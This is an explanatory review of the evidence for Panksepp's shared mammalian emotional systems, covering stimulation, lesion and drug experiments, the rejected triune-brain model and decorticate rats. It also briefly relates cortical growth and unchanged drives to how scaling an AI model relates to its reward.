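# Shared mammalian emotion systems and the growth of the human cortex

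## The claim and the parts of the brain it concerns

Mammals share a set of brain circuits that lie beneath the cerebral cortex and produce basic emotional and motivated behaviour: exploring, fleeing, attacking, mating, caring for young, crying out when separated from companions, and playing. Humans have these circuits too, along with a far larger cortex than any other primate. Several writers on the brain and on AI have concluded from this that our ancestors became much cleverer while their motivations stayed roughly the same.

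The argument has three steps.

1. Mammals share subcortical circuits for emotion and drive ("subcortical" means lying below the cortex). This step rests largely on the work of Jaak Panksepp, the neuroscientist who coined the term "affective neuroscience" and argued for seven inborn emotional systems. Davis and Montag (2019), in *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience*, describe the regions behind these systems as "largely homologous" across mammals, meaning that different species inherited them from the same structures in a common ancestor.
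2. The human cortex grew much larger, and it grew unevenly. According to Chin, Chang and Holmes (2022), in *Beyond Cortex*, the growth fell disproportionately on association cortex, the parts of the frontal, temporal and parietal lobes that lie between the areas for the senses and for movement.
3. Human cognition therefore changed greatly, and human motivation little. A preprint that has not yet passed peer review, *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), gives a computational version of this idea: the cortex expanded quickly because growth only required more copies of a standard circuit, whereas inborn drives depend on specialised cells that take far longer to evolve.

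The conclusion does not follow from the two premises alone. Shared ancestry does not determine how much each lineage later changed its circuits, and a larger cortex might change what people want as well as how well they get it. Most of the dispute is about these two points.

If intelligence grew in our lineage because a general-purpose learner got larger while the drives stayed the same, then making an AI model larger might also make it more capable without changing what it aims at.

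### The structures

The cortex is the folded sheet of tissue on the outside of the brain's two hemispheres. Some of its areas receive signals from the eyes, ears and skin, and others send commands towards the muscles. Association cortex combines information from these areas and supports more complex thought. Signals from every sense except smell reach the cortex through the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain.

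The brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord. Its networks keep an animal breathing and time movements such as swallowing, which uses dozens of muscles in exact order and must be coordinated with breathing to keep food out of the airway. The periaqueductal gray (PAG), a region of grey matter around a fluid-filled canal, lies in the midbrain, the upper part of the brainstem. Suryanarayana, Robertson and Grillner (2022), in *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution*, review experiments in which stimulating different parts of the PAG made mammals flee, freeze or utter threatening calls, or dulled their pain. Networks at this level can trigger and carry out a whole movement, while the forebrain fits the movement to the animal's needs and goals.

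The hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the forebrain, regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature, sleep and sex, and contributes to aggression and parental care. The amygdala, a cluster of 13 groups of cells inside the temporal lobe, helps an animal learn which sights, sounds and smells go with danger or reward. It also projects to the hypothalamus. *Evolutionary development of the amygdaloid complex* lists this projection among the features common to all four-limbed vertebrates.

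The striatum sits deep in each hemisphere and helps select which action an animal takes. Much of its dopamine comes from cells in the midbrain, which fire in a burst when something striking appears. Dopamine in the striatum affects the choice of action and what the animal learns from the result. These midbrain cells also send branches directly to the brain's movement centres, making them readier to act before the striatum can respond.

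The amygdala and striatum are subcortical but learn from experience, so "subcortical" does not mean "inborn". *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* groups the striatum with the cortex because the striatum learns.

### Affect, emotion and motivation

Affect is how good or bad a state feels. Motivation is whatever makes an animal pursue or avoid things, whether or not the animal feels anything. Emotion is harder to define. Panksepp used "primary emotional system" to mean an inborn subcortical circuit that produces one kind of emotional action, such as flight. He held that the circuit also produces the feeling that goes with the action. He wrote the names of these systems in capitals, as in FEAR, to distinguish them from the everyday words.

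Hunger shows why the terms need separating. It feels unpleasant and motivates behavior, but Panksepp left it off his list of emotions and classed it as a homeostatic affect, one tied to a bodily need. Researchers can study motivation by watching what an animal will work for, but they have no direct measure of feeling, even in humans, as Davis and Montag acknowledge. Any statement about affect in animals therefore needs an extra argument.

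An inborn drive also differs from the things a person learns to want or do because of it. Davis and Montag give the example of people under threat, who over the ages learned to reach for a sword, and later a pistol, instead of clenching their fists. The anger or fear may be the same even though the response is new. People also want promotions and pensions, which no other mammal does. So the claim that human motivation changed little can only be true of the drives, not of the particular things people pursue.

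### Four meanings of "conserved"

Biologists call a feature "conserved" when lineages have kept it through evolution. For a part of the brain, "conserved" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Calling a brain system "shared" can mean that two species have the same ancestral plan, with the same parts connected in the same way. The standard test is the lamprey, a jawless fish whose lineage split from ours about 560 million years ago. Suryanarayana and colleagues report that the connections of its dopamine cells are practically identical to those in mammals, and that the network that drives water over its gills closely resembles the one that drives our lungs. However, the number of neurons in almost every structure rose markedly from early vertebrates to mammals.

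The claim can mean that these parts of the brain have kept the same relative size. Across species, the size of a brain part varies in a regular way with the size of the whole brain, a relationship known as allometry. Researchers fit a line to measurements from other species, use it to predict the part's size in a brain as big as a human's, and compare that prediction with the actual human size. A part can therefore double in volume and still be smaller than predicted.

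"Shared" can mean having the same cell types, which biologists now identify by the pattern of active genes in each cell. Lamanna, Hervas-Sotomayor and colleagues (2023), in *A lamprey neural cell type atlas illuminates the origins of the vertebrate brain*, measured gene activity in 159,381 cells from adult and larval lampreys, sorted the adult cells into 151 types and compared them with a mouse atlas. Broad families of cells matched well, which suggests that the common ancestor of lampreys and mice already had them, but new types could still have evolved later. The lamprey lacked the characteristic neurons of the cerebellum and the cells that wrap nerve fibres in insulating myelin in the mouse brain.

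Finally, it can mean that the circuit does the same job and directs the animal towards the same goals. The claim about motivation depends on this sense, which is the hardest to establish. As Chin and colleagues point out, even a structure that has kept its volume can work very differently after changes to its cells, chemistry or wiring.

The striatum is conserved in plan but not in relative size. Its plan is very old. In both lampreys and mammals, it contains two populations of output neurons, which carry different dopamine receptors and act on the rest of the circuit by different routes. Barger, Hanson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence for evolutionary specialization in human limbic structures*, compared humans with monkeys and apes, using data in which the striatum measured 14.3 cubic centimetres in humans and 6.1 in chimpanzees. Although the human striatum was more than twice as large,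 it was significantly smaller than predicted for a monkey or ape with hemispheres as big as ours. Neither finding settles whether the goals the striatum serves have changed.

### The triune brain

The idea that old drives lie beneath a newer intellect is much older than the present claim, and its best-known version is wrong. From the 1960s the American neuroscientist Paul MacLean argued that humans have a "triune" brain, made of three parts that evolution added in sequence. In his scheme, as summarised in *Art therapy and neuroscience*, a reptilian brain (parts of the midbrain and forebrain base) controlled instinct and routine. An old mammalian brain, the limbic system, added maternal care, vocal communication and play. A new mammalian brain, chiefly the neocortex (the layered sheet that makes up most of the human cortex), added language and reasoning. *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune*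 quotes MacLean's comparison of the three to interconnected computers, each with "its own special intelligence, its own subjectivity".

The scheme persists in psychology. In *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (2020), Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen checked 20 introductory textbooks published between 2009 and 2017. Fourteen discussed brain evolution, and 86% of those contained at least one error of this sort. But they say that people who study the evolution of nervous systems unanimously reject the layered picture.

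Part of the problem is that species evolved along separate branches rather than in a single line from simple to complex. The line leading to mammals split from the line leading to reptiles and birds roughly 340 million years ago, near the beginning of amniote life, so mammals did not descend from anything like a modern lizard. Complex brains also evolved independently in several other groups, including octopuses, some sharks and birds.

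The more serious error concerns how new structures arise. Evolution mostly modifies existing parts. Cesario and colleagues give the example of the bat's wing, which is a modified forelimb and not an extra appendage. The mammalian cortex likewise developed from the pallium, a region of the forebrain that all vertebrates have, and the ancestor of all vertebrates already had both a pallium and a hypothalamus. *Five Breakthroughs*, a review of brain evolution, traces the neocortex, hippocampus and amygdala to the pallium, which means that core parts of MacLean's second layer came from the same tissue as his third. The review dates a forerunner of the hypothalamus to before the first vertebrates, so the hypothalamus may be older than the pallium. But any such difference in age goes back more than 500 million years and has no bearing on what happened after our ancestors split from the other apes.

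None of this refutes the claim about cognition and motivation, because that claim is about how fast parts of the brain changed, while MacLean's was about when they first appeared. A bat's forelimbs and hindlimbs are equally old, but only the forelimbs became wings. Similarly, the pallium and hypothalamus could both be ancient, and one could have changed far more than the other in the human line. *Mammalian Brains Seen through the Lens of Evolution* (2026) also rejects the idea that new circuits replaced old ones, and argues that many ancient circuits in the brainstem and spinal cord remain essential in mammals.

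Some current versions of the claim avoid describing parts of the brain as old or new. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher according to Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns within a lifetime, and a steering subsystem, which holds the inborn drives. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* adopts this division and contrasts it with MacLean's. It treats both subsystems as ancient and assigns compassion, social bonding and curiosity to steering, where MacLean's scheme would suggest only the baser urges.

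Still, the failure of the triune brain model weakens the claim somewhat, because researchers can't assume that old brain structures have stayed unchanged. Chin and colleagues object to treating subcortical structures as evolutionarily stagnant, and they see ample evidence of change in every brain system. Even the preprint, which is generally favorable to the claim, notes that the midbrain has gained new cell types in recent evolutionary time. Researchers have to measure whether the drives stayed the same while the cortex grew.

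### Training, reward and scale in AI models

The learning-and-steering division borrows its vocabulary from machine learning. An AI model here means a network with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes those weights so that the model's outputs score better. In reinforcement learning, the score comes from a reward function. For the chess program AlphaZero, the reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the program developed all of its strategy by training to increase that reward. Scaling means giving a model more weights, or training it on more data with more computation, usually without changing the basic learning method. Large language models first learn to predict text. Developers then commonly adjust them through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and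 its predictions serve as the reward. A developer can therefore change the network's size and its reward function independently.

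## Stimulation, lesion and drug experiments behind the seven systems

The evidence that mammals share emotional drives comes largely from experiments in which researchers activated, damaged or drugged a small part of an animal's brain and watched what the animal did. Panksepp based his list of seven systems on these experiments, some of which began before he was born. They are good evidence that mammals inherit subcortical circuits for emotional action, but much weaker evidence that there are exactly seven systems. Methods that activate one type of cell at a time have since shifted some of the boundaries between the systems.

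### How Panksepp identified an emotional system

A researcher implants a thin electrode in an animal's brain, waits until the animal can move about freely, and passes a weak current through the electrode. At some subcortical points the current produces a complete emotional behaviour, such as an organised attack or an attempt to flee. The researcher then tests whether the animal seeks or avoids the current, for example by giving it a lever that switches the current on or off, or by running the current only while the animal is in one part of its cage. The stimulation is rewarding if the animal works for it or returns to that place, and punishing if the animal works to stop it or stays away.

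In early work on rats, published in 1971, Panksepp used electrical stimulation to produce two kinds of attack, as Davis and Montag recount. In one, an agitated rat attacked another rat. In the other, a rat quietly bit a mouse, as a predator would. The rats worked to turn off the current that produced the angry attack but worked to get more of the current that produced the quiet biting. A researcher who recorded only the attacks, and not whether the rats sought or avoided the current, would have classified both as aggression. Panksepp assigned the angry attack to RAGE, and later work linked the quiet biting to SEEKING, the system for exploring and pursuing.

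Panksepp (2011), in *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans*, set out what he expected of a primary emotional system, beyond its place below the cortex and the feeling he ascribed to it:

- It produces a characteristic but flexible pattern of action, along with changes in the internal organs.
- Only a few stimuli can set it off before the animal has learned anything.
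- The arousal lasts longer than the event that triggered it.
- It affects which sights, sounds and smells the brain processes, and so what the animal learns.
- Higher brain regions come to regulate it as the animal matures.

Researchers have not tested all of these properties equally. Panksepp acknowledged that nobody had studied the lasting arousal well, and he called the effect on perception and learning more speculative. In practice, a circuit qualified as one of the seven systems mainly because stimulating it produced a recognisable action that the animal would work to repeat or stop.

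He also divided emotional life into three levels. Primary processes are inborn actions and the raw feelings that he thought came with them. Secondary processes come from conditioning, as when an animal learns to fear a sound that came before a shock. Tertiary processes are thoughts, plans and reflections, which depend on the cortex. Davis and Montag give the example of someone who disturbs a hornets' nest. Running from the stings is a primary process, becoming wary of that spot is secondary, and deciding to call pest control is tertiary.

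Panksepp expected mammals to be most alike at the primary level and least alike at the tertiary level. His experiments mainly concern the primary level because, as he said, the available methods reveal little about thought in animals.

### SEEKING

The SEEKING system makes an animal sniff, explore its surroundings and go after whatever it might need. The regions *Integrative Model of Human-Animal Interactions* lists for it include the ventral tegmental area (a cluster of midbrain cells) and the medial forebrain bundle, a thick tract of fibres that links those cells to the lateral hypothalamus and the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. Dopamine is the best-known transmitter, though glutamate, opioids and orexin also promote SEEKING.

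The classic evidence began with an accidental observation by the psychologist James Olds. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999), he was using a hand-held button to give a rat quarter-second bursts of current in an open enclosure when he noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last burst. Olds and Milner then reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954) that the current itself worked as a reward.

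In Olds's pedal box, a rat received current only when it stepped on the pedal, and it got no other reward. When the pedal did nothing, rats still pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay in front of the box's only opening. After that they pressed it about five times an hour or less. When the pedal delivered rewarding stimulation, they pressed it 200 times or more in the first hour.

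This was hard to explain with the psychology of the time, which held that rewards work by reducing a need or discomfort. Olds pointed out that his animals worked to turn something on as well as to turn discomfort off. *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward* (Rolls, Burton and Mora, 1980) reported self-stimulation sites in monkeys too, extending earlier work on the rat's hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens and amygdala.

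### RAGE and FEAR

Walter Hess, a Swiss physiologist and Nobel laureate, implanted electrodes in cats and found that stimulating the hypothalamus readily produced rage. He called it "sham rage", which suggests that the cats acted angry without being angry. Panksepp writes that Hess later admitted he chose the label so that behaviourists would not sideline his work, and that he privately believed the anger was real. Neither the label nor Hess's private opinion is evidence of what the cats felt.

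Fernandez de Molina and Hunsperger later used lesions to test how the parts of the circuit depend on one another. Davis and Montag summarise the results. Stimulating a cat's medial amygdala, medial hypothalamus or PAG could produce rage, but stimulating the amygdala no longer did so after damage to the hypothalamus or the PAG. Rage from stimulating the hypothalamus required the PAG but not the amygdala, and rage from stimulating the PAG required neither the amygdala nor the hypothalamus. Cats with small PAG lesions also stopped hissing at dogs or attacking them, which shows that the damage affected responses to a real threat as well as to electrical stimulation. The PAG seems to organise the attack, while the amygdala and hypothalamus act through it. Glutamate and the peptide substance P both promote rage in this circuit.

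However, *Recent advances in understanding the role of the hypothalamic circuit during aggression* explains that electrical stimulation activates passing fibres as well as the cells near the electrode, so researchers can't be sure which neurons caused a behaviour. Optogenetics avoids much of this problem. Researchers use a virus or genetic engineering to give chosen neurons a light-sensitive channel, then switch those neurons on by shining light into the brain. Other light-sensitive proteins switch neurons off.

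Lin, Boyle and colleagues (2011), in *Functional identification of an aggression locus in the mouse hypothalamus*, used this method on the ventrolateral part of the ventromedial hypothalamus (VMHvl), which is less than a millimetre long in mice. Stimulating it with light made male mice attack other males, females and even inanimate objects. Electrical stimulation of the same area did not, and no one had previously produced attacks in mice by stimulating the brain. Silencing the area stops natural attacks between males, according to *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression*. This shows that mice also need the VMHvl for ordinary fights, which stimulation alone could not have established.

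The attacks on objects fit Panksepp's idea that these circuits begin without a fixed target. But normally the neurons' firing depends on which animal is present. *Ventromedial Nucleus of the Hypothalamus Neurons Under the Magnifying Glass* describes recordings in which the neurons fired more when a male intruder arrived, and more still as the encounter turned into an attack. When the intruder was female, the neurons fired less as the pair moved towards mating.

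The FEAR system runs from the amygdala through the hypothalamus to the PAG, and its chemical signals include glutamate and the stress hormone CRF. Panksepp reports that stimulating it produces similar fear responses in rats, cats and primates. In the early 1950s, researchers found that cats would learn new habits to escape or avoid stimulation of the hypothalamus, so the current could motivate learning much as a painful shock would. Later findings in cats complicated this result, because at some points in the posterior hypothalamus the current may have been rewarding at first and unpleasant as it continued, so whether a site counts as rewarding or punishing can depend on how long the current lasts.

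FEAR may also be more than one system. The Scientist's *Mapping the Neural Circuit of Social Avoidance* cites a 2013 paper by Silva and colleagues on independent hypothalamic circuits for fear of predators and fear of other members of the same species. A mouse may freeze or flee in both cases, so someone observing only its behavior could reasonably infer a single circuit.

### LUST and CARE

The LUST system drives courtship and mating. Its main parts lie in the amygdala, the preoptic area at the front of the hypothalamus, and the ventromedial hypothalamus. Sex hormones act on all three, and the peptides oxytocin and vasopressin also contribute.

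Some evidence on LUST comes from the VMHvl, the same patch of tissue that controls attack. Many neurons there carry a receptor for oestrogen, and David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech activated these cells with light at different strengths. According to *Female mouse tears contain an anti-aggression pheromone*, the mice only mounted when the stimulation was weak, both mounted and attacked as it grew stronger, and only attacked when it was strongest. If mounting belongs to LUST and attack to RAGE, one group of cells can drive both systems, and how active the cells are determines which one appears.

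Mounting is not always sexual, though. *Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior* reports that female mice mount other females after three days alone. The weakly stimulated males might have been asserting themselves, in which case we would learn little about LUST from the experiment. The group of cells may also contain subgroups that stronger light activates in turn. Either way, the experiment makes it hard to separate the two systems cleanly on a map of the hypothalamus.

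The CARE system makes adults nurse, groom and protect their young. It centres on the preoptic area, which connects to the dopamine cells of the midbrain, and it depends heavily on oxytocin and prolactin, hormones that also control milk production and release. Mice of both sexes become poor parents when researchers destroy a group of preoptic neurons that make the peptide galanin. Virgin males often attack pups, but activating these neurons makes them groom the pups instead. This is very direct evidence for an inborn drive, since the males have never raised young. It also shows that an animal can have a circuit it does not normally use.

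### PANIC/GRIEF and the need for company

The PANIC/GRIEF system makes a young animal cry out when it loses contact with its mother or companions. *Integrative Model of Human-Animal Interactions* lists regions for it including the preoptic area, the dorsomedial thalamus, the dorsal PAG and the anterior cingulate. The anterior cingulate is part of the cortex, so the systems are less purely subcortical than Panksepp's definition suggests.

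Panksepp's best evidence here came from drugs. In the 1970s he worked at Bowling Green State University in Ohio, where a senior colleague, J. P. Scott, was studying the cries of puppies left alone. Panksepp had noticed that withdrawal from opioid drugs resembles the distress of a broken relationship. He reasoned that the brain's own opioids might normally provide the comfort of company, so an opioid drug ought to comfort an animal that was alone. According to Davis and Montag, the group gave separated puppies low doses of morphine, and the drug soothed their crying. The low doses matter because larger ones cause drowsiness, which would also reduce crying.

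Panksepp's laboratory then mapped the points in the guinea pig brain where stimulation produces distress calls. In 1980 he proposed that opioids underlie social attachment in general. Opioids also quiet isolated chicks, so the link between opioids and separation distress may be older than mammals.

Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) found cells in the hypothalamus that track whether an animal has company. *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard (preprint 2023), treats the need for company as a homeostatic drive that builds up with deprivation, like hunger. The team housed adult female mice alone for up to five days, then measured how much they interacted when they next met another mouse. In most strains, longer isolation led to more contact.

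The researchers then recorded from neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus. Of the neurons that responded, about 26% were active while a mouse was alone and fell silent when company arrived, and the other 74% became active on reunion. When the researchers activated the isolation neurons with light, mice that lived in groups, and so presumably had enough company, sought more contact. The mice also avoided the chamber where they received this stimulation. Silencing the isolation neurons reduced the rebound after real isolation. Activating the reunion neurons also reduced it, and mice preferred the chamber where they received that stimulation. The brain apparently has separate signals for missing company, which mice avoid, and for having had enough, which they like.

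Stimulating the isolation neurons increased a mouse's contact with its companion even when the stimulation ended before they met. The brief stimulation had left the mouse in a motivated state, which is relevant to Panksepp's criterion of lasting arousal. Panksepp had said that this kind of test was lacking.

Silencing the reunion neurons, however, did not make the rebound any larger, perhaps because the researchers had labelled only some of the relevant cells. *Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior* describes a similar population in the preoptic area, with results that depended on the method. Temporarily silencing the neurons reduced social investigation, calls and mounting. Killing them reduced only mounting, and activating them in group-housed mice increased investigation and calls but not mounting. Other cells may partly compensate after permanent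 damage. A single lesion or stimulation experiment, including most of the older ones, could therefore give a misleading picture of what a group of cells does.

Liu and colleagues tested six strains, and the rebound ranged from weak or absent in two of them to strong in the FVB/NJ strain. So even within one species, the strength of a social drive can vary a good deal with genetic background.

### PLAY

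Young rats chase, wrestle and pin each other. *Crying With Laughter*, an article on tickling methods, reports that Panksepp measured this play by counting pins, because bouts often ended with one rat holding another on its back for two or three seconds. Two decades later he began tickling rats by hand, flipping and pinning them in much the same way.

Rats respond to tickling with short chirps at around 50 kHz, too high for people to hear. In threatening situations they make longer calls at about 22 kHz. Panksepp regarded the chirps as a sign of positive feeling because rats would press a lever to stimulate themselves at every point in the brain where electrical stimulation produced chirps. This links the chirps to reward, but the chirps alone do not establish that the rat feels joy.

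Lesions helped to locate the play system. Damage to the parafascicular region of the thalamus reduced pinning by 73%, and the rats also made fewer attempts to start play. Rats that have lost their cortex still play, which led researchers to look in the midbrain. Transmitters in this system include dopamine, glutamate and opioids.

Gloveli, Simonnet and colleagues (2023), in *Play and tickling responses map to the lateral columns*, looked for the neurons involved in play and tickling responses in the rat's PAG, which divides into columns that run from front to back. They first injected four rats with muscimol, a drug that suppresses neurons, then tickled them or invited them to chase a hand. The rats chirped less and were less willing to play. Strong tickling on the belly still produced some chirps, so the drug had not simply removed their ability to make sounds.

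Next, the team recorded from 85 neurons in five playful rats. Belly tickling changed the activity of 70 of them. Chasing the hand involves little or no touch and very different movements from tickling, so a neuron that responds strongly to both is probably related to playfulness itself. Such neurons clustered in the lateral column. They responded less when the researchers tickled rats on a high, brightly lit platform, which makes rats anxious and suppresses play.

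Finally, when the researchers used light to silence the lateral column, rats chirped less when tickled and spent less time playing with other rats. The evidence on social play is thin, however. It came from three rats with the silencing protein, and the overall test of whether light affected them differently from control rats was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.089), although a follow-up comparison for the period with the light on was (p = 0.016). The evidence for the lateral column comes from the drug, recording and silencing experiments together.

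*Effects of reduced kinematic and social play experience on affective appraisal* found that rats with restricted experience of play responded to human tickling as positively as other rats did, though individual rats varied widely. This supports the idea that the response is inborn, at least for the passive side of play. Responding well to a partner in a real play fight may still take practice.

### Why seven?

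In 1982 Panksepp listed four systems, which he named Expectancy, Rage, Fear and Panic. He later added LUST, CARE and PLAY as he came to think the evidence for them was good enough. He considered social dominance but left it out because he thought animals acquired it through experience.

Other omissions depend on how one sorts feelings. Panksepp separated sensory affects, such as the pleasantness of a taste, from emotions, as he did homeostatic affects such as hunger. He classed disgust as a sensory affect, although many lists of basic human emotions include it, among them the psychologist Paul Ekman's. Ekman, who started from facial expressions, did not list play, lust or care.

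Hunger is harder to separate from the emotional systems because it meets much of what Panksepp asked of one. Neurons in the hypothalamus drive eating, and an animal will work for food. According to Davis and Montag, he set hunger apart because emotional affects were more relevant to personality and mental illness. That distinction is sensible for a psychiatric theory, but it doesn't describe a difference in the brain. Findings on social need make it look even less natural, since a mouse's need for company grows in isolation and fades with contact, much as hunger grows without food and fades with eating.

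The circuits also overlap. In Panksepp's *Subcortical Sources of our Cross-Species Emotional Feelings and Psychiatric Implications*, SEEKING, LUST, CARE and PLAY all arise from stimulation along the medial forebrain bundle, so a rat that presses a lever for current there could in principle be activating any of them. The PAG also has many functions, which according to *The integrated brain network that controls respiration* include defensive, social and sexual behaviour, vocal calls, and the control of pain, itch and the urge to cough.

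Overlap does not by itself refute the list. Two systems can share an output, as speaking and chewing both use the jaw, and the play neurons in the lateral column of the PAG sit beside columns that researchers associate with fear and escape. Separate populations may exist where electrode experiments show only a mixture. But finer maps could just as easily split Panksepp's categories, as the work on fear of predators and fear of other animals suggests, so the number of systems depends partly on the scale of the map.

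Behavioural experiments show that animals' rewarding states are not all the same. Rats can learn to tell stimulation of the hypothalamus from stimulation of the septum, and animals can distinguish the effects of morphine from those of cocaine. These findings do not establish how many distinct primary affects there are, and Davis and Montag, who are sympathetic to the theory, say that much more research is needed before anyone can be sure of the number.

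White (2026), in *Affect before diagnosis*, is more confident and treats the seven systems as established, arguing that no one has refuted their core findings in three decades. This is reasonable for the finding that subcortical stimulation produces coherent emotional actions. It does not settle where one system ends and another begins, because some of the difficulties with those boundaries come from experiments using tools that Panksepp lacked when he drew up the list.

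The range of species is also narrow. Researchers have produced aggression by electrical stimulation in cats, rats, monkeys and chickens, but the main evidence for PLAY comes from rats, and that for separation distress from dogs, guinea pigs and chicks. Most of the cell-by-cell work uses mice. Panksepp says that results are similar in all mammals tested, but those are a small sample of more than 6,000 species. Researchers have not run the same test of any one system in all the species listed here.

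The exact number of systems matters less to the larger claim about human motivation than how broad the categories are. Two species could both have RAGE and CARE but differ greatly in what triggers each system, how easily it starts, and which one dominates when they conflict.

### Evidence about action and evidence about feeling

Panksepp concluded from these experiments that the animals have feelings. He argued that rewards and punishments routinely come with feelings in humans. In his view, anyone who denies the same of other mammals has to assume that they learn through some unconscious process of reinforcement, which he thought nobody had demonstrated.

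He also argued that small currents produce reward and punishment most easily in the lower parts of the brain, whereas stimulating the cortex should work better if feelings arose only when the cortex interpreted signals from below. This does not follow, because White describes the lower circuits as more concentrated and more sensitive, and a small current in a dense bundle of fibres would affect a large network wherever in that network the feeling arose. Reward is also not clearly absent from the cortex. Rolls and colleagues included the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, in their study of monkeys because earlier work on nerve fibres had implicated it in self-stimulation.

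If one circuit produces both the action and the feeling, as Panksepp held, researchers can use the action as a stand-in for the feeling. Liu and colleagues' experiments on social need complicate this. They stimulated separate branches of the isolation neurons. Activating the branch to the habenula, a small region that handles unpleasant events, made mice avoid the place where it happened but did not make them more sociable. Activating the branch to another part of the hypothalamus made mice eat less but did not make them avoid anything. The unpleasantness and at least some of the behaviour therefore depend on different branches. When two species share an emotional action, researchers still have to test separately whether animals of each species would work to start it or to stop it.

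## Mammals without a cortex, and the cortex's control of older systems

Electrically stimulating a point below the cortex can make an animal attack or flee, but the current might send signals up to the cortex, which would then organise the behaviour. Removing the cortex tests this. If an animal still attacks, mates and plays after the operation, the rest of its brain can produce those actions. Any difference from a normal animal suggests what the cortex contributes.

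Researchers have removed different amounts of brain tissue. Decortication removes the cortex, or only the neocortex, and leaves the striatum and the structures beneath it. Other operations remove the whole telencephalon, including the striatum and amygdala, so little remains above the thalamus and hypothalamus.

### Rage and reward

In 1928 the American physiologist Philip Bard reported that cats flew into a rage after he removed both cerebral hemispheres. As the anaesthetic wore off, they arched their backs, lashed their tails and put out their claws. According to lecture notes from Columbia University, this rage differed from ordinary anger because harmless stimuli set it off, it faded quickly once the stimulus stopped, and it had no proper target, so some cats bit themselves. When Bard cut further back and disconnected the posterior hypothalamus, the coordinated rage disappeared.

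A cat can produce an organised display of rage without its cerebral hemispheres, but the display starts too easily, ends too soon and is not directed at anything in particular. The quick fading fits poorly with Panksepp's expectation that arousal in a primary emotional system would outlast the event that triggered it. In cats, the forebrain may help sustain that arousal.

The cortex does more than hold rage back. When Bard and Vernon Mountcastle later removed only the neocortex, their cats became unusually placid. The cats became easy to enrage only after further operations on older parts of the forebrain, including the amygdala. Apparently some parts of the forebrain promote rage and others restrain it, so the result of an operation depends on which parts the surgeon leaves.

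Reward also survives the loss of most of the forebrain. In 1973 Joseph Huston and Alexander Borbély reported that rats with this damage could learn a simple action when stimulation of the hypothalamus followed it. Their follow-up, *The thalamic rat* (1974), again described learning for this reward. In *Hypothalamic self-stimulation in rats with one hemisphere isolated anterior to the midbrain* (1983), researchers removed the telencephalon on one side of the brain and cut the forebrain off from the brainstem on the other. The rats still worked for stimulation of the hypothalamus on either side. But one telencephalon remained in place, and signals might have crossed from it to the intact brainstem on the other side.

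### Mating, parenting and play in decorticate rats

Rats cope well without a cortex. *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (Merker, 2007) reviews the experiments and reports that, once the rats have recovered, a casual observer would not be able to tell them from normal rats in an ordinary cage. They climb, swim, groom, eat and defend themselves. Females that lose their cortex as newborns can raise pups to maturity, although their care is deficient in some respects. Both sexes can mate with normal partners, but they leave out some of the usual movements and perform others abnormally.

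A competent partner can hide a decorticate male rat's deficits in mating. Researchers first inferred that decorticate males could copulate because normal females that lived with them for long periods became pregnant. Whishaw and Kolb (1985) watched the rats directly and found that the female's hopping, turning and kicking regulated the male's approaches and helped him succeed. The males had kept an organised sexual drive, but the females provided some of the timing.

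Researchers have studied play most closely. Panksepp, Normansell and colleagues (1994), in *Effects of neonatal decortication on the social play of juvenile rats*, removed the cortex from newborn rats and later tested them in pairs. Two decorticate rats pinned each other about half as often as two normal rats did, and their pins were shorter. But they invited play as much as normal rats, and measurements from an electronic platform showed no difference in the vigour of their movements. When a decorticate rat played with a normal one, the two pinned each other equally often.

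The same team removed smaller areas to find out why pinning fell. Removing the frontal cortex shortened pins but did not make them rarer. Removing the parietal cortex, which handles touch, cut the number of pins by 65%, although the rats still touched each other's backs about as often. Numbing the skin over the front of the back reduced pinning in normal rats and abolished it in rats without parietal cortex. Panksepp and his colleagues concluded that poorer touch and movement might explain why the rats pinned less, with their urge to play largely unaffected.

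Pellis, Pellis and Whishaw (1992), in *The role of the cortex in play fighting by rats*, had already found the same 50% drop in pinning and explained it differently. Their decorticate rats attacked playmates as often as normal rats did and were just as likely to defend themselves, but they used a different type of defence. A normal juvenile tends to roll onto its back, which leads to a pin, whereas the decorticate juveniles used defences typical of adults. The gap in pinning narrowed as the normal rats grew up and began to defend themselves in the same way. The cortex may therefore hold back the escalation of defence in young rats and keep the two animals in close contact for longer.

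The two explanations are compatible, because a rat with a poor sense of touch might also choose a different defence. Both teams found that the drive to play survived, though a researcher who counted only pins would have concluded that it had fallen by half.

Decorticate rats lose the ability to make some fine adjustments to their play, and later work traced part of that ability to the motor cortex. According to *The modulation of play fighting in rats*, rats need the cortex to change how they play in different contexts. Rats that lost only the motor cortex at ten days of age did not change their defence with age in the normal way, but they still adjusted it to different partners. Rats that lost it as adults could also still adjust to a partner's status. Age-related changes in defence and adjustments to partners therefore seem to depend on different cortical circuits.

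Panksepp took the results to mean that all the primary emotional urges "remain intact" after early removal of the neocortex. The play experiments support this claim well, because two laboratories measured the same behaviour and agreed on the main finding. "Intact" is too strong for mating and maternal care, which the rats could still do, but less well. Much of the evidence also comes from caged rats with food at hand and tolerant companions, so it does not establish how a decorticate rat would fare if it had to find food, avoid predators and compete for a mate.

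### Children born with almost no cortex

In hydranencephaly, a baby loses most of its cerebral hemispheres before birth, for example through a stroke. The body absorbs the damaged tissue, and fluid fills the space inside a normally shaped skull. In 1999, Alan Shewmon and two colleagues published case reports on four children with little or no cortex. They described children who could tell familiar people from strangers, responded with suitable emotion, had musical preferences and learned simple associations. They judged all four to be conscious by the standards of an ordinary neurological examination.

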